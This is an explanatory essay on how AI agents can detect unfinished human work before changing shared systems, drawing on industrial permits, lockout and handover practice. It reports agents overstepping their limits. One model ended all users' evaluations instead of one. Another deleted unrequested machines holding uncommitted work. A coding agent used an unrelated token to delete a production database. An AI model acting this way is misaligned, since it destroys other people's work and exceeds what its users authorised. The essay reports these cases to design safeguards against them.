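# How autonomous agents can detect concurrent human work before changing shared systems

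## Permits, locks and handovers, and why agents need equivalents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Depending on its permissions, it can edit files, restart servers or delete the contents of a database. Most of these are shared systems, meaning equipment, data or software that more than one person or agent can change. A person may be halfway through a job on one of them when the agent starts its own. Chemical plants, offshore platforms and power companies have had the same problem between fitters and operators for decades, and they manage it with work permits, personal locks and formal handovers between shifts.

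Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a small example of this difficulty. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation, a test running on a server, because it was no longer producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. Anthropic calls the jobs costly but does not say how much was lost.

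Anthropic classifies the episode as recklessness, its loose term for cases where a model appears to ignore safety constraints that are explicit or plain common sense. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and believes the final version is much better. Its list of destructive acts from internal sessions includes others that affected colleagues, such as force-pushing over another developer's branch, which replaces the shared copy of that person's code. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The rate of damage to other people's work is harder to determine. Anthropic had difficulty imitating the long sessions on networked computers where these incidents happen, so its automated tests gave it no clear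 idea of how severe they could be.

The other users' evaluations were concurrent human work, meaning work that a person has started on a shared system and not finished. This includes work that nobody is attending to at the moment. A researcher who starts an evaluation and goes home still has work in progress, although it may appear in a list of running processes as just one more line with a familiar-looking name.

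Human work in progress is easy to miss. Often it is paused. If an engineer stops converting a database at six in the evening with half the tables done and closes the connection, the database looks idle at midnight. Work may also be unsaved, as when a colleague's changes to a configuration file exist only in an editor window. Sometimes the record is somewhere else, as when a team agrees in a chat channel to leave a server alone until Thursday. And some information is only in one person's head, such as the knowledge that a folder named "old" holds the only good copy of the data. An agent that inspects only its target will see no activity in any of these cases and could wrongly conclude that the target is free.

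### Three industrial practices

A permit to work is a written authorisation for one job on named equipment, on which the issuer states the hazards, the precautions and who is responsible. It protects against the dangers of the job itself, such as welding near vapour or cutting into a pipe that carries something toxic, and against one job interfering with another. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes permits as a means of communication between the people who run a site and the people who carry out the work, and as a way to avoid conflicts between activities. The titles of the people involved vary, and HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005) aims, among other things, to harmonise them. In the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a requester applies for the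 permit, an authorised person on the plant side reviews and issues it, and an acceptor holds it while the job runs. When the job is done, the acceptor surrenders the permit and the authorised person cancels it. If the job stops early, the permit is suspended, and nobody may work under it until an authorised person reissues it. Suspended status matters for agents because it identifies equipment that may be in pieces even though nobody is currently working on it.

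Lockout and tagout protect workers from machines that start up or release stored energy during servicing. The worker first isolates the machine by separating it from every source of energy or material. Lockout holds the isolation in place with a physical lock, while tagout marks it with a warning tag that does not physically prevent anyone from operating the machine. A supervisor issues a permit, but the employee who does the servicing applies the lock and normally removes it, under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, a plain-English guide to the rule, repeats the rule's caution that tags can create a false sense of security. The warnings in the Mythos Preview incident were like tags, because the command still went through despite them.

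Shift handover is the transfer of responsibility, and of knowledge about unfinished work, from one crew to the next. It guards against the incoming crew taking charge of a plant with a wrong picture of its condition. According to HSE's *shift handover* page, the outgoing crew prepares, the two crews exchange information, and the incoming crew cross-checks that information as it assumes responsibility. HSE wants the exchange done face to face, in speech and in writing, with both crews jointly responsible, so a handover doesn't have an issuer and a holder as a permit does. HSE adds that many accidents, most of them involving planned maintenance, have followed communication failures at handover, and that such a failure was one of many factors in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster.

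Permits and locks both assume that one person controls the equipment and another does the job. The operator of a pump knows what it connects to and which other jobs are open nearby, while the fitter knows which bolts are out, so neither knows enough to act safely alone. A permit gives the fitter the operator's information and limits what the fitter may do, and a lock lets the fitter prevent the operator from starting the pump. OSHA calls the person who applies the lock the "authorized employee" and anyone who operates the machine or works in the area an "affected employee". The employer or the authorized employee must notify affected employees before the lock goes on and after it comes off.

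An agent with broad credentials tends to fill both roles at once. In the evaluation incident, the researcher asked the model to end one job. It ended everyone's jobs, so its access evidently covered them all, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone else having to approve the command before it ran. Narrower credentials would help but wouldn't be enough, because many legitimate tasks, such as restarting a server or changing the structure of a shared database, affect everyone who uses the system.

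Software teams already have counterparts to the three practices, though the fit is loose.

| Industrial practice | Who issues it and who holds it | Digital counterparts | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to work | An authorised person on the plant side issues it; the acceptor holds it during the job | Tickets (entries in a queue of planned or open work); change freezes (periods when nobody may alter a system) | People can often make a change without opening a ticket |
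| Lockout/tagout | The worker who does the job applies it and removes it | Locks on files and database records; leases (locks that expire unless their holder renews them) | A lease can expire while its holder is still at work, and some digital locks only warn |
| Shift handover | The outgoing crew prepares it; the incoming crew checks it and takes over | Session notes, left by a person or agent for whoever continues the task | The reader often cannot question the writer |

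Unlike the other entries, a change freeze is closer to the reverse of a permit, since it forbids all changes for a period. An agent has the same reason to look for it, because somebody has made a decision about the system that is not visible in the system itself.

### Stale reads and lost updates

Database engineers have terms for collisions between parties who each do their own job correctly. Most of what follows needs only two of these terms.

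A stale read is acting on information that was true when read and has since changed. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a travel example:

An agent reads "trip date = 14 June" and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books a flight for the 14th.

A lost update happens when one party silently overwrites another party's change without knowing of it. The example here comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on systems of several agents:

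Two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug in a different function. Each writes the file back, and the later write erases the earlier agent's work without raising an error.

The same problem would arise in the second example if either agent were a person. It is older than agents. *Detecting the Lost Update Problem Using Unreserved Checkout* (Nielsen and LaLiberte, 1999) describes how web servers could detect it when several people edit the same document. Khan says his travel booking is a constructed scenario, but he also reproduced a real silent lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, using the project's own regression test.

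A stale read makes the agent's own action wrong but leaves the other person's work intact, whereas a lost update destroys that work. Neither term fits the evaluation incident particularly well. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model had outdated information or overwrote anyone's edits. It meant to target one job, but its action affected all of them. An agent fully protected against stale reads and lost updates could still do this, so concepts from database theory are not enough on their own.

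### What differs between an agent and a plant operator

Timing is the most obvious difference. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model reasons for seconds to minutes, while its tools execute in milliseconds. For a plant operator, deciding and acting take more similar amounts of time. Someone who decides to open a valve may have to walk to it and turn it, which gives a colleague time to shout a warning. An agent spends nearly all its time between looking and acting, when others can change what it has read, and almost none on the action itself, when others might stop it.

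An agent also knows only what its tools return. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a returned value stays in the agent's context (the running text from which the model works), and the agent treats it as current at every later step unless it reads the value again or receives a message about the change.

They recorded one consequence of this on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. A faulty rollout had left three services running a bad version, and Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later takes a small share of live traffic, for one of the three. Agent A listed the services. At 4.5 seconds, Agent B checked its service's version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that version. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired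 the three services it had found. Both agents reported success, but the cluster still had a canary on the bad version that would raise no alarm until traffic reached it. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident it had to fix.

More checking may not be enough, since the agent had received the information and set it aside. The two agents also never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own set of things to change, a common precaution in coding tools, would not have prevented the error.

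Databases largely solved this problem for themselves long ago. One classical method makes each party lock whatever it reads or writes until it has finished. Another lets everyone proceed, checks for conflicts at the end, and makes one party start again if there is a conflict. Lyu and colleagues tried both on ten workloads built to make agents collide. Without coordination, the agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial (two parties each waiting for the other) and ran at only 1.04 times the speed of one agent at a time. Checking at the end forced 0.95 restarts per trial, ran slower than one agent at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for. Database transactions hold locks for milliseconds, but a reasoning model holds them for minutes, and a restart throws away minutes of reasoning. Many commands also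 take effect on the live system as soon as they run, rather than on a private copy that could be discarded.

These collisions were between agents, in tests designed to produce them, so they don't show how often an agent runs into a person. People are also harder for these methods to handle than agents are. They keep a file open for an afternoon or leave a job half done over a weekend, and software can't abort and rerun their work. Lyu and colleagues have a better method, which notifies an agent when something it relied on has changed and leaves the agent to repair its plan. But it works by intercepting agents' tool calls, and a colleague typing in an unsaved document makes none. This sort of concurrency control assumes that everyone works through the system that applies it. Permit systems instead assume that work happens outside the system and goes unrecorded unless a person writes it down,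 which is probably the best reason for agent designers to study them.

The last difference is that no talk in the control room reaches an agent. Operators learn a great deal by being in the room, such as who has gone out to which pump and what the night crew was complaining about. HSE notes that communication often suffers when a company moves control of a plant into a central room, and that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant. An agent is even further removed, because it can't learn what people tell each other until someone types it somewhere that a tool can fetch.

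Some evidence suggests that making an agent stop and think helps. Anthropic took real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the act, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times. The model was generally less likely to take the destructive step when it deliberated first. Anthropic also found that in these cases the model often treated obstacles as things "to bulldoze through" rather than as reasons to pause and ask the user. Because all the sessions had already gone wrong, the result does not show how often agents act destructively in ordinary use. Deliberation is also limited to what the agent has found out, so a pause is most useful if the agent spends part of it gathering information.

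### The sequence of steps

Taken together, the industrial practices and the two database faults suggest an order of work for an agent that is about to change a shared system:

1. Identify the target: establish exactly which objects the change will affect and who depends on them.
2. Consult the register, meaning any record of work in progress that is available before a change, such as a permit board, a ticket queue or a list of locks.
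3. Look for traces, the evidence of work that the worker did not record on purpose, such as an open session or an unsaved file.
4. Claim the target, usually with a lock or a lease, so that people and other agents can see that a change is coming.
5. Recheck immediately before acting. Where the system allows it, the agent uses a conditional write, a change that the system accepts only if the target is still in the state the writer last saw.
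6. Make the change, and leave other people's edits intact.
7. Hand over: write down what changed and what remains unfinished, and release the claim or pass it on.

The first step would have been decisive on the evaluation server because it would have listed the jobs the command was going to end, for comparison with the one job the researcher had named. Steps 2 and 3 are separate because a register contains only what people have entered.

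Steps 4 and 5 are easy to put in the wrong order. If an agent checks before it claims, a person can start work in between, and the gap may be long if the model reasons for minutes. OSHA also requires the claim to come first when workers isolate machines. The worker attaches the lock, deals with any stored energy, and then verifies that the isolation has worked before starting the job.

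## Identifying the right target and who depends on it

Every later step depends on the agent having identified the right target, and more careful checking at those steps would not make up for a mistake here. An agent that means to delete one server but has the address of another may search the ticket queue for the first, find nothing, and delete the second. Or it may run all its checks on the second server, correctly find it idle, and delete it even though nobody asked for that.

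A chlorine release at the Olin Corporation's plant in Freeport, Texas, in May 2025 followed the first pattern. The plant needed a new rupture disc, a plate that bursts to relieve excess pressure, and the work documents correctly named disc RD-217N. But the operations team isolated, emptied and tagged the piping around an identical disc, RD-217S. Two contract workers followed the documents and began to take apart the holder of RD-217N, which still had liquid chlorine behind it. About 8,000 pounds escaped and seriously injured one employee. *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), compares this accident with two others in which contractors opened live equipment by mistake. The isolation at Olin seems to have been sound apart from its location. The operator and the contractors had not walked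 to the site together, where they could have compared the number on the permit with the number on the tag.

### How plants identify equipment

Plants give each reactor, pump and valve its own number. Pipes are harder to identify, because they run a long way and look alike. An American standard, ASME A13.1, recommends labels close to valves and flanges (the bolted joints between lengths of pipe), beside bends and branches, and where a pipe passes through a wall or floor. These labels identify the pipe, but they don't show where on it to work.

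The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, advises plants to mark each opening on the pipe itself. The permit issuer and the worker then inspect the site together and check that the worker knows the location.

The PEMEX refinery at Deer Park, Texas, had a thorough procedure for confirming where to cut a pipe. An operator and a separate coordinator told the crew where to cut. The crew then stuck two pieces of orange tape on the pipe, pointing to where they understood the cut should be, and both sides signed and dated the tape during a joint inspection. The refinery issued the permit only after that. It matters that the crew placed the tape, because anyone who knows the right pipe can easily see when the tape is on the wrong one. An operator who just points at a pipe and asks whether that is clear learns little from a yes.

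Workers can also trace the line by following the pipe on foot from a point they are sure of, such as a locked valve, to the place where they are about to open it. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on labels being in the right place.

The CSB's measured evidence for marking comes from outside the chemical industry. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wants surgeons to mark the patient's skin as close as possible to the incision, and the team to confirm the patient, procedure and side in the operating room. Organisations that joined its study and adopted its tools had 46% fewer cases with an identifiable risk of wrong-site surgery at scheduling, 63% fewer in the pre-operative area and 51% fewer in the operating room. These figures count cases at risk, not actual wrong-site operations. The CSB also cites a government figure that people who call 811, the number for having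 utility companies mark buried lines, have a 99% chance of digging without an incident, but this is hard to interpret without the rate for people who dig without calling.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

The Formosa Plastics plant at Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in groups of similar reactors. On the evening of 23 April 2004, an operator was washing out reactor D306 and next had to go down a floor to drain the water. The CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went to reactor D310 instead, which was in the middle of a batch. Because the operator died, the CSB reconstructed his actions from the state of the valves and hoses and interviews with survivors.

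D310's bottom valve would not open because an interlock, a device that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe, held it shut whenever the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch. D310 was at about 70. The operator apparently thought the valve was faulty, and he opened it by connecting an emergency air hose that bypassed the interlock. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and the vapour exploded, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

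Both the reactor and its control panel were labeled D310, but the layout made it easy to mistake D310 for D306 because the two reactors stood in the same position within their groups of four. The panel also had lamps showing whether each valve was open. Investigators found D306's bottom valve open. If the operator had left it that way, a lamp showing a closed bottom valve was a sign that he was at another reactor.

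The best clue was that the valve would not open. D306 had its top hatch open and a pressure washer inside, so it could not have been under pressure, which meant that either something was broken or this was not D306. Operators on the upper level could have used their instruments to find out which, but workers on the lower level didn't normally carry radios, so asking meant climbing the stairs. Under company rules, the operator also needed a supervisor's permission to use the air hose, though the supervisor did not have to be present. The shift supervisor said the operator never asked for permission.

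A command can also be refused because a resource is in use or a credential lacks permission. The agent can often override the refusal, for example with a force option or a more powerful credential. But an agent that does so immediately won't find out whether the refusal was only a fault or the first evidence that the target is wrong.

Formosa's plant in Delaware City, Delaware, had two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key without going to the reactor. Company policy required this so that the control room would not be empty. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Someone who approves an agent's request to "delete the old test server" is in much the same position as the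 control-room operator, unless the request shows which server the agent has found.

### The wrong flange at Deer Park

PEMEX Deer Park's tape procedure applied to cutting and drilling pipes, but not to opening flanges. On 10 October 2024, a crew from the contractor Repcon had to remove 15 blinds (metal plates that close off a pipe at a flange) from ARU6, a unit the refinery had emptied for maintenance. The twin unit, ARU7, was running, and in one place identical pipes from the two units stood five feet apart. None of the four workers removing the blinds had worked in that area before.

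Two of them climbed to this point in the afternoon to remove Blind 407 but unbolted the ARU7 flange instead. It burst open at 4:23 p.m. More than 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, escaped before responders closed the flange nearly an hour later. One of the two men died near the top of the ladder. The gas also drifted into a neighbouring unit and killed another contractor about 250 feet away. Thirteen more contract workers went to medical facilities for evaluation.

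The crew had plenty of cues to go by:

| Cue | Where it was or what it showed | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered tag for Blind 407 | On a platform railing above the correct pipe | The two men did not see it |
| Unlocked flange-locking device | On the ARU7 flange | The crew used these devices to find blinds, but PEMEX meant them only to secure blinds during full shutdowns |
| Painted circle and cross | On the correct ARU6 flange | Nobody had to erase old marks, so a mark might date from an earlier job |
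| Drawing | Blind 407 on a pipe connected to nothing, next to Blind 408 | Blind 408 was really several yards away on another pipe |
| Locked valve | On the ARU6 pipe | From the work platform it seemed to line up with the ARU7 pipe |
| Position of the ARU7 blind | Open, as on a pipe in use | The crew believed that the whole unit was shut down and did not look |

Tracing the pipe from the deck above would have revealed the mistake, because the bends that made the valve seem to line up with the wrong pipe were visible from there. Labels on the two pipes might also have revealed it, but there were none. The permit also required an operator to be present when the crew opened this flange, but none was. When investigators later showed the surviving worker photographs of blinds, he correctly identified which were open and which were closed. So he knew how to make the check, but he had been looking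 for flange-locking devices and had found one.

A server name that ends in "staging" is the same kind of marker. It shows what somebody once intended the server for, but nothing ensures that the server's contents match the name.

The contractor who died downwind was not involved in the job. The CSB criticises the permit for omitting the danger to his unit, where many other contractors were working. To identify the target properly, the refinery should also have asked who else could be harmed by opening it.

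### Two agents with the wrong target

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3. The model looked for them in one namespace, a compartment within which each name is unique, and did not find them. Without asking, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees. A worktree is a working copy of a code project and can contain changes not yet committed to the project's history. The model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

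OpenAI attributes this sort of misbehaviour to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed, though it reports that the absolute rates are low. Under a permit to work, by contrast, workers may do only the job it names. Git, the usual tool for managing worktrees, refuses by default to remove one that contains uncommitted changes. The force option overrides that safeguard, as the air hose overrode one at Illiopolis. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model met a refusal first or used force from the start.

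In the second case, PocketOS, a small business that makes reservation and customer-record software for car-rental companies, temporarily lost its live data. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one delete command containing the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

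That was on Friday 24 April 2026. The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Live Science cautions that such a confession is generated text, not a sign of real understanding, so it may not accurately explain why the model acted. Still, checking whether other environments shared the volume would probably have prevented the loss.

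The PocketOS agent had an exact, permanent identifier, but the object it identified covered more than the agent assumed. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and gives separate queries for inspecting each. In the Railway support thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a user recalls that creating a volume used to create it in all environments. One identifier could therefore cover both staging and production, and a read-only query could have shown this before the deletion.

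A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. Another customer had lost a volume earlier that month, and an employee had to explain this difference in Railway's thread *Postgress volume lost*. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the 48-hour delay now applies to both kinds of deletion.

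Other agents have also mistaken one environment for another. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 took a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

### A procedure for agents

The agent starts by resolving each name in the request to the permanent identifier that the platform assigned when it created the object. A name isn't enough, because somebody can delete a server called "build-3" and give the same name to a new one, and two namespaces can each contain a "build-3". The agent should then use the identifier in the command itself. If the command contains a name, a wildcard or "the current project" instead, the platform resolves it again when the command runs, and the target may be different.

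An identifier doesn't show what an object is used for, so the agent should also start from something it is sure of, such as the live application's settings, and follow them to the database and storage that the application uses. If the target is among the resources it finds, the target is in production, whatever its name suggests. The PocketOS agent could have traced the connection from the live database to its volume before deleting anything.

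If an agent can't find a named target, it should stop making changes. The object may already be gone, the agent may be in the wrong namespace or lack the credentials to see it, or the user may have misremembered the name. None of these possibilities justifies assuming that a similar object is the right one. The agent can keep reading, and it helps to search other namespaces and report what is there. If it finds only two of three targets, it should probably ask before changing those two, because the missing one may mean that it is in the wrong place and has found different objects with the same names.

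The agent should next identify the object's owners and dependents. An owner has the authority to decide that the object is no longer needed, and a dependent is anyone whose work stops or changes if it is deleted. Platforms often record who created an object, but the agent should not treat a blank owner field as permission to delete. The agent can also list the running processes, the accounts they run under, the attached storage and the services that connect to the object. This list will be incomplete. For example, the people waiting for rental cars on that Saturday would not have appeared in any query to Railway. When an object is in production, the agent should assume that it has dependents whom no tool can list.

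The last part is to compare the scope of the command with the scope of the request. Let *R* be the set of objects that the request covers, and *C* the set that the command would change, including anything it takes along, such as backups. The agent may go ahead only if *C* ⊆ *R*, meaning that the command changes nothing outside the request. The command in the Mythos Preview incident would not have passed. At PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion, so *R* was empty for deletions and any deletion would have failed the test. Some tools offer a dry run, which lists the objects a command would affect without changing them. Without one, the agent has to work out *C* from read-only queries and the documentation for the route it is going to use.

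The platform can enforce part of this comparison. Abdelwahab says the token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. A token limited to staging would probably have blocked the deletion, or at least forced the agent to look elsewhere for access.

Many requests don't define *R*. "Clean up the old test machines" leaves the agent to decide which machines are old and which are for testing. The agent can propose a list and let the user's approval of that list define *R*. This review serves the same purpose as the joint inspection, but it works only if the list shows the identifiers, environments, owners and any running work, so that the user can spot a mistake. The approval should cover only the listed identifiers. After the accident, PEMEX adopted a similar rule for people: the worker who will remove a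 blind signs the tag on it, and a replacement has to sign again before opening anything. A second agent that takes over a deletion should likewise identify the targets for itself.

These checks take almost no time for a file that the agent created a minute ago in its own folder, because the answers are obvious. A shared machine requires a handful of queries, but running them is much quicker than spending a day rebuilding bookings from payment records.

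### The three machines, step by step

Applied to the request that GPT-5.6 Sol received, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The agent records that *R* contains machines 1, 2 and 3, and looks up each name in the namespace. It finds none of them, so it makes no changes.
2. It searches for the exact names in the other namespaces that it has permission to read. If it finds them, it notes their identifiers and asks the user to confirm the location, since a machine with the right name in an unexpected place may be a namesake. Suppose that it finds nothing.
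3. It notices machines 5, 6 and 7. They may be what the user meant, so it looks up their owners and lists their processes and worktrees, without stopping or removing any. There are active processes, and machine 6 appears to have uncommitted work.
4. It compares the scopes. A command to delete these machines would have a *C* of 5, 6 and 7, none of which is in *R*.
5. It reports to the user that machines 1, 2 and 3 are not in any namespace it can read, that 5, 6 and 7 exist and are in use, and that it has changed nothing. It asks whether the first three are already gone or are somewhere else.

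If the user replies that 5, 6 and 7 were the right machines after all, *R* changes and the comparison passes. But the processes and the uncommitted work may belong to a colleague who hasn't finished, so the agent still has to find out who started the processes and whether the work is still open.

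## Checking the register of open work

Once an agent knows its target, the quickest way to find out whether somebody is still working on it is to check a register. In an industrial plant, this is usually a board or rack that holds the permits for all current jobs. It mainly helps people who aren't doing the job, such as an operator who needs to know whether a pump is in pieces before starting it. An agent about to change a shared system is in the same position as the operator.

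### What each stage of a permit means to a third party

The IChemE Safety Centre's guide divides the life of a permit into stages and lists HSE's 2005 guidance on permits among its references. That guidance is usually called HSG250, after its number in HSE's series. The table follows the guide's stages and adds advice on displaying permits from HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a summary that refers readers to HSG250 for detail.

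| Stage | What happens on site | What a third party can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone names the equipment and the job | Work is coming, but the equipment should still be intact |
| Hazard assessment | Planners consider the risks, including conflicts with other jobs, and inform everyone whom the job affects | Which other equipment and people the job could affect |
| Isolation and issue | Workers isolate the equipment; an authorised person then issues the permit to the acceptor | The equipment is out of service, and a named person holds the job |
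| Display | Staff arrange the permits systematically in a suitable place | Which equipment is isolated or under maintenance |
| Suspension | Work stops early, and someone assesses the risks of leaving the job inactive | Nobody is at the equipment, but it may be incomplete |
| Reissue or transfer | An authorised person reactivates the permit, or a new acceptor takes it over | Work is active again, perhaps with a different person to ask |
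| Hand-back | The acceptor surrenders the permit; the authorised person confirms that the equipment is safe and cancels it | The equipment is available again |

In this sequence, workers isolate the equipment before anyone issues the permit. A pump can be out of service while its permit is still unsigned, and an operator who looks only at issued permits will miss it. The operator will also miss a pump that is out of service when its permit has been surrendered but not yet cancelled. It is safest to treat the equipment as unavailable from the first isolation until the permit is cancelled.

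A permit's expiry is easy to misread. The Safety Centre gives the example of high-risk permits that are valid for up to 12 hours or until the end of the shift. When a permit expires, the crew loses its authority to continue, but the equipment stays as they left it.

Some companies make suspended jobs easy to notice. In Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work* (2025), a set of flow charts from an Australian power company, everyone on the job signs off when the permit is suspended. If the job has an isolation board, the outgoing person in charge then puts an orange lock and a warning tag on it. Only the official who suspended the permit may fetch the key. Someone who knows nothing about the job can see from the board that it is unfinished.

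Permits can also affect one another. Scott (1992), in the HSE paper *Management of Safety*, points out that two jobs may rely on the same isolation, so a crew that removes it at the end of one job could endanger the people on the other. Scott's model form has a box near the top for the numbers of related permits and isolation certificates.

Equipment may still be unsafe to use after workers have handed it back. Barrett and Scott's *Permits Around the World* reviewed the permit systems of about 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites in 2012, using surveys made for insurers. It describes a pump that maintenance workers handed back with a drain hose still attached. The site inspection had missed the open drain valve, and when operators filled the pump, hydrocarbon escaped into an area where a team was working.

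### Piper Alpha

Occidental's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea produced oil and later also gas. Treating the gas produced condensate, a flammable liquid. One of two pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the oil export line while the other stood by. Each pump had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), the valves were about 8 metres above the pumps and 15 metres away, so that liquid could drain from them into a vessel. Someone standing at pump A could not easily see whether its valve was in place.

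On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for two jobs. One permit covered work on the pump, including the coupling to its motor, and the other covered testing of its relief valve. (The Society of Petroleum Engineers article *Process Safety* counts three jobs because it separates the coupling repair from the pump's preventive maintenance.) Workers removed the relief valve and almost certainly closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a plate bolted over the end, but nobody tested the flange for leaks.

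The valve was still off when the day shift ended at six. The crew decided to finish the next day rather than work overtime, according to *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), the Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary of the official inquiry. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it without telling the operations staff the status of the job. The permit for the pump was also suspended overnight, but work on the pump had not begun.

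At about 21.45, pump B tripped and the operators could not restart it. *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* (Marsh, 2023) explains that liquid was then building up in the separation system and would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The operators knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that the work had not started. Macleod and Richardson think it would not have been unreasonable to consider using it. To bring it back, the operators had to restore its electrical power and open its suction and discharge valves. The valves were not locked shut, so the operators could open them from a panel beside the pump after reconnecting the air supply.

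At about 22.00, an explosion in the gas compression module ruptured an oil line, and the oil fire then broke three high-pressure gas pipelines, at about 22.20, 22.50 and 23.20. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two members of a rescue boat's crew, 167 in all. The first leak may have been as small as 30 kilograms. The pipelines, the fire-water pumps that nobody could reach to start, and the failure to evacuate contributed much more to the death toll than the permits did.

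Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had little physical evidence because most of it was on the seabed. No senior platform manager survived, but the control-room operator did, and he described the sequence of alarms. Other witnesses remembered a sustained, high-pitched screech just before the flash. The attempt to return pump A to service, the loose fit of its blind flange and the leak from that flange are all inferences. The inquiry judged this sequence the most likely cause but could conclusively rule out few of the alternatives, although many of them required several unlikely events for which there was no evidence.

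Later accounts often leave out the uncertainty. CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a one-page safety bulletin, says the pump was restarted at about 10 p.m., whereas Macleod and Richardson write only that people believe the operators took steps to reinstate it. What those operators knew about the relief valve is also partly inferred. The evidence about the permit system is probably firmer, because many survivors could describe the everyday routine. Even if the leak came from somewhere else, the permit system still had the faults that the inquiry found.

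### Why the permits did not warn the operators

Someone had written a permit for the relief valve, but the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office, so an operator would have had to leave the control room to find it that evening. Staff filed the permits there by trade, not by location, so an operator checking pump A needed to guess which trade might be working on it. CCPS gives a slightly different account, in which the supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room and the two permits probably ended up in different places. In both accounts, nobody could see all the open work on pump A by looking in one place.

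The two permits also did not refer to each other, which may have done more damage than the way they were filed. The operators knew about a permit for pump A and knew, correctly, that nobody had started that job. If they had known nothing, they might have asked around, but their information seemed complete, so they had no obvious reason to. Filing by equipment number alone might not have helped either, because the relief valve had its own number, PSV-504. A search for the pump would have found the valve's permit only if something connected the two.

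Shift handover was another chance to pass on the information. The crews discussed the pump but not the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. One staff member told the inquiry that it was a surprise to learn some of what was going on. In 2013, Cullen recalled that there had been no clear handover procedure, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*.

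Occidental's written permit procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site together and sign off the permit. But sign-off fell at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handover, and maintenance staff got used to signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. Lead production operators did not review suspended permits at the change of shift. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a workshop of the US National Academies that he sometimes went to the control room for a signature on an electrical isolation permit, found nobody there, and waited for an operator to come back. He had not known about the relief-valve work either. In other years the platform had normally shut down for several weeks while workers tested those valves, but in 1988 it kept producing.

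CCPS lists other routine departures from the procedure. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results, and operations staff often suspended or closed a permit without inspecting the site. The lead safety operator monitored the system but reported no problems, and management took the lack of complaints to mean that all was well. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) highlighted this criticism from Cullen's report. A rigger had died on the platform ten months earlier in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers, and a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about permits at corporate headquarters in 1988.

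A good register might not have been the best protection. SPE argues that isolating the pump with a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe, would have prevented the disaster. A spade works even if nobody reads the permit. But the operators would still have needed the register to learn why the spade was there and whether they could remove it.

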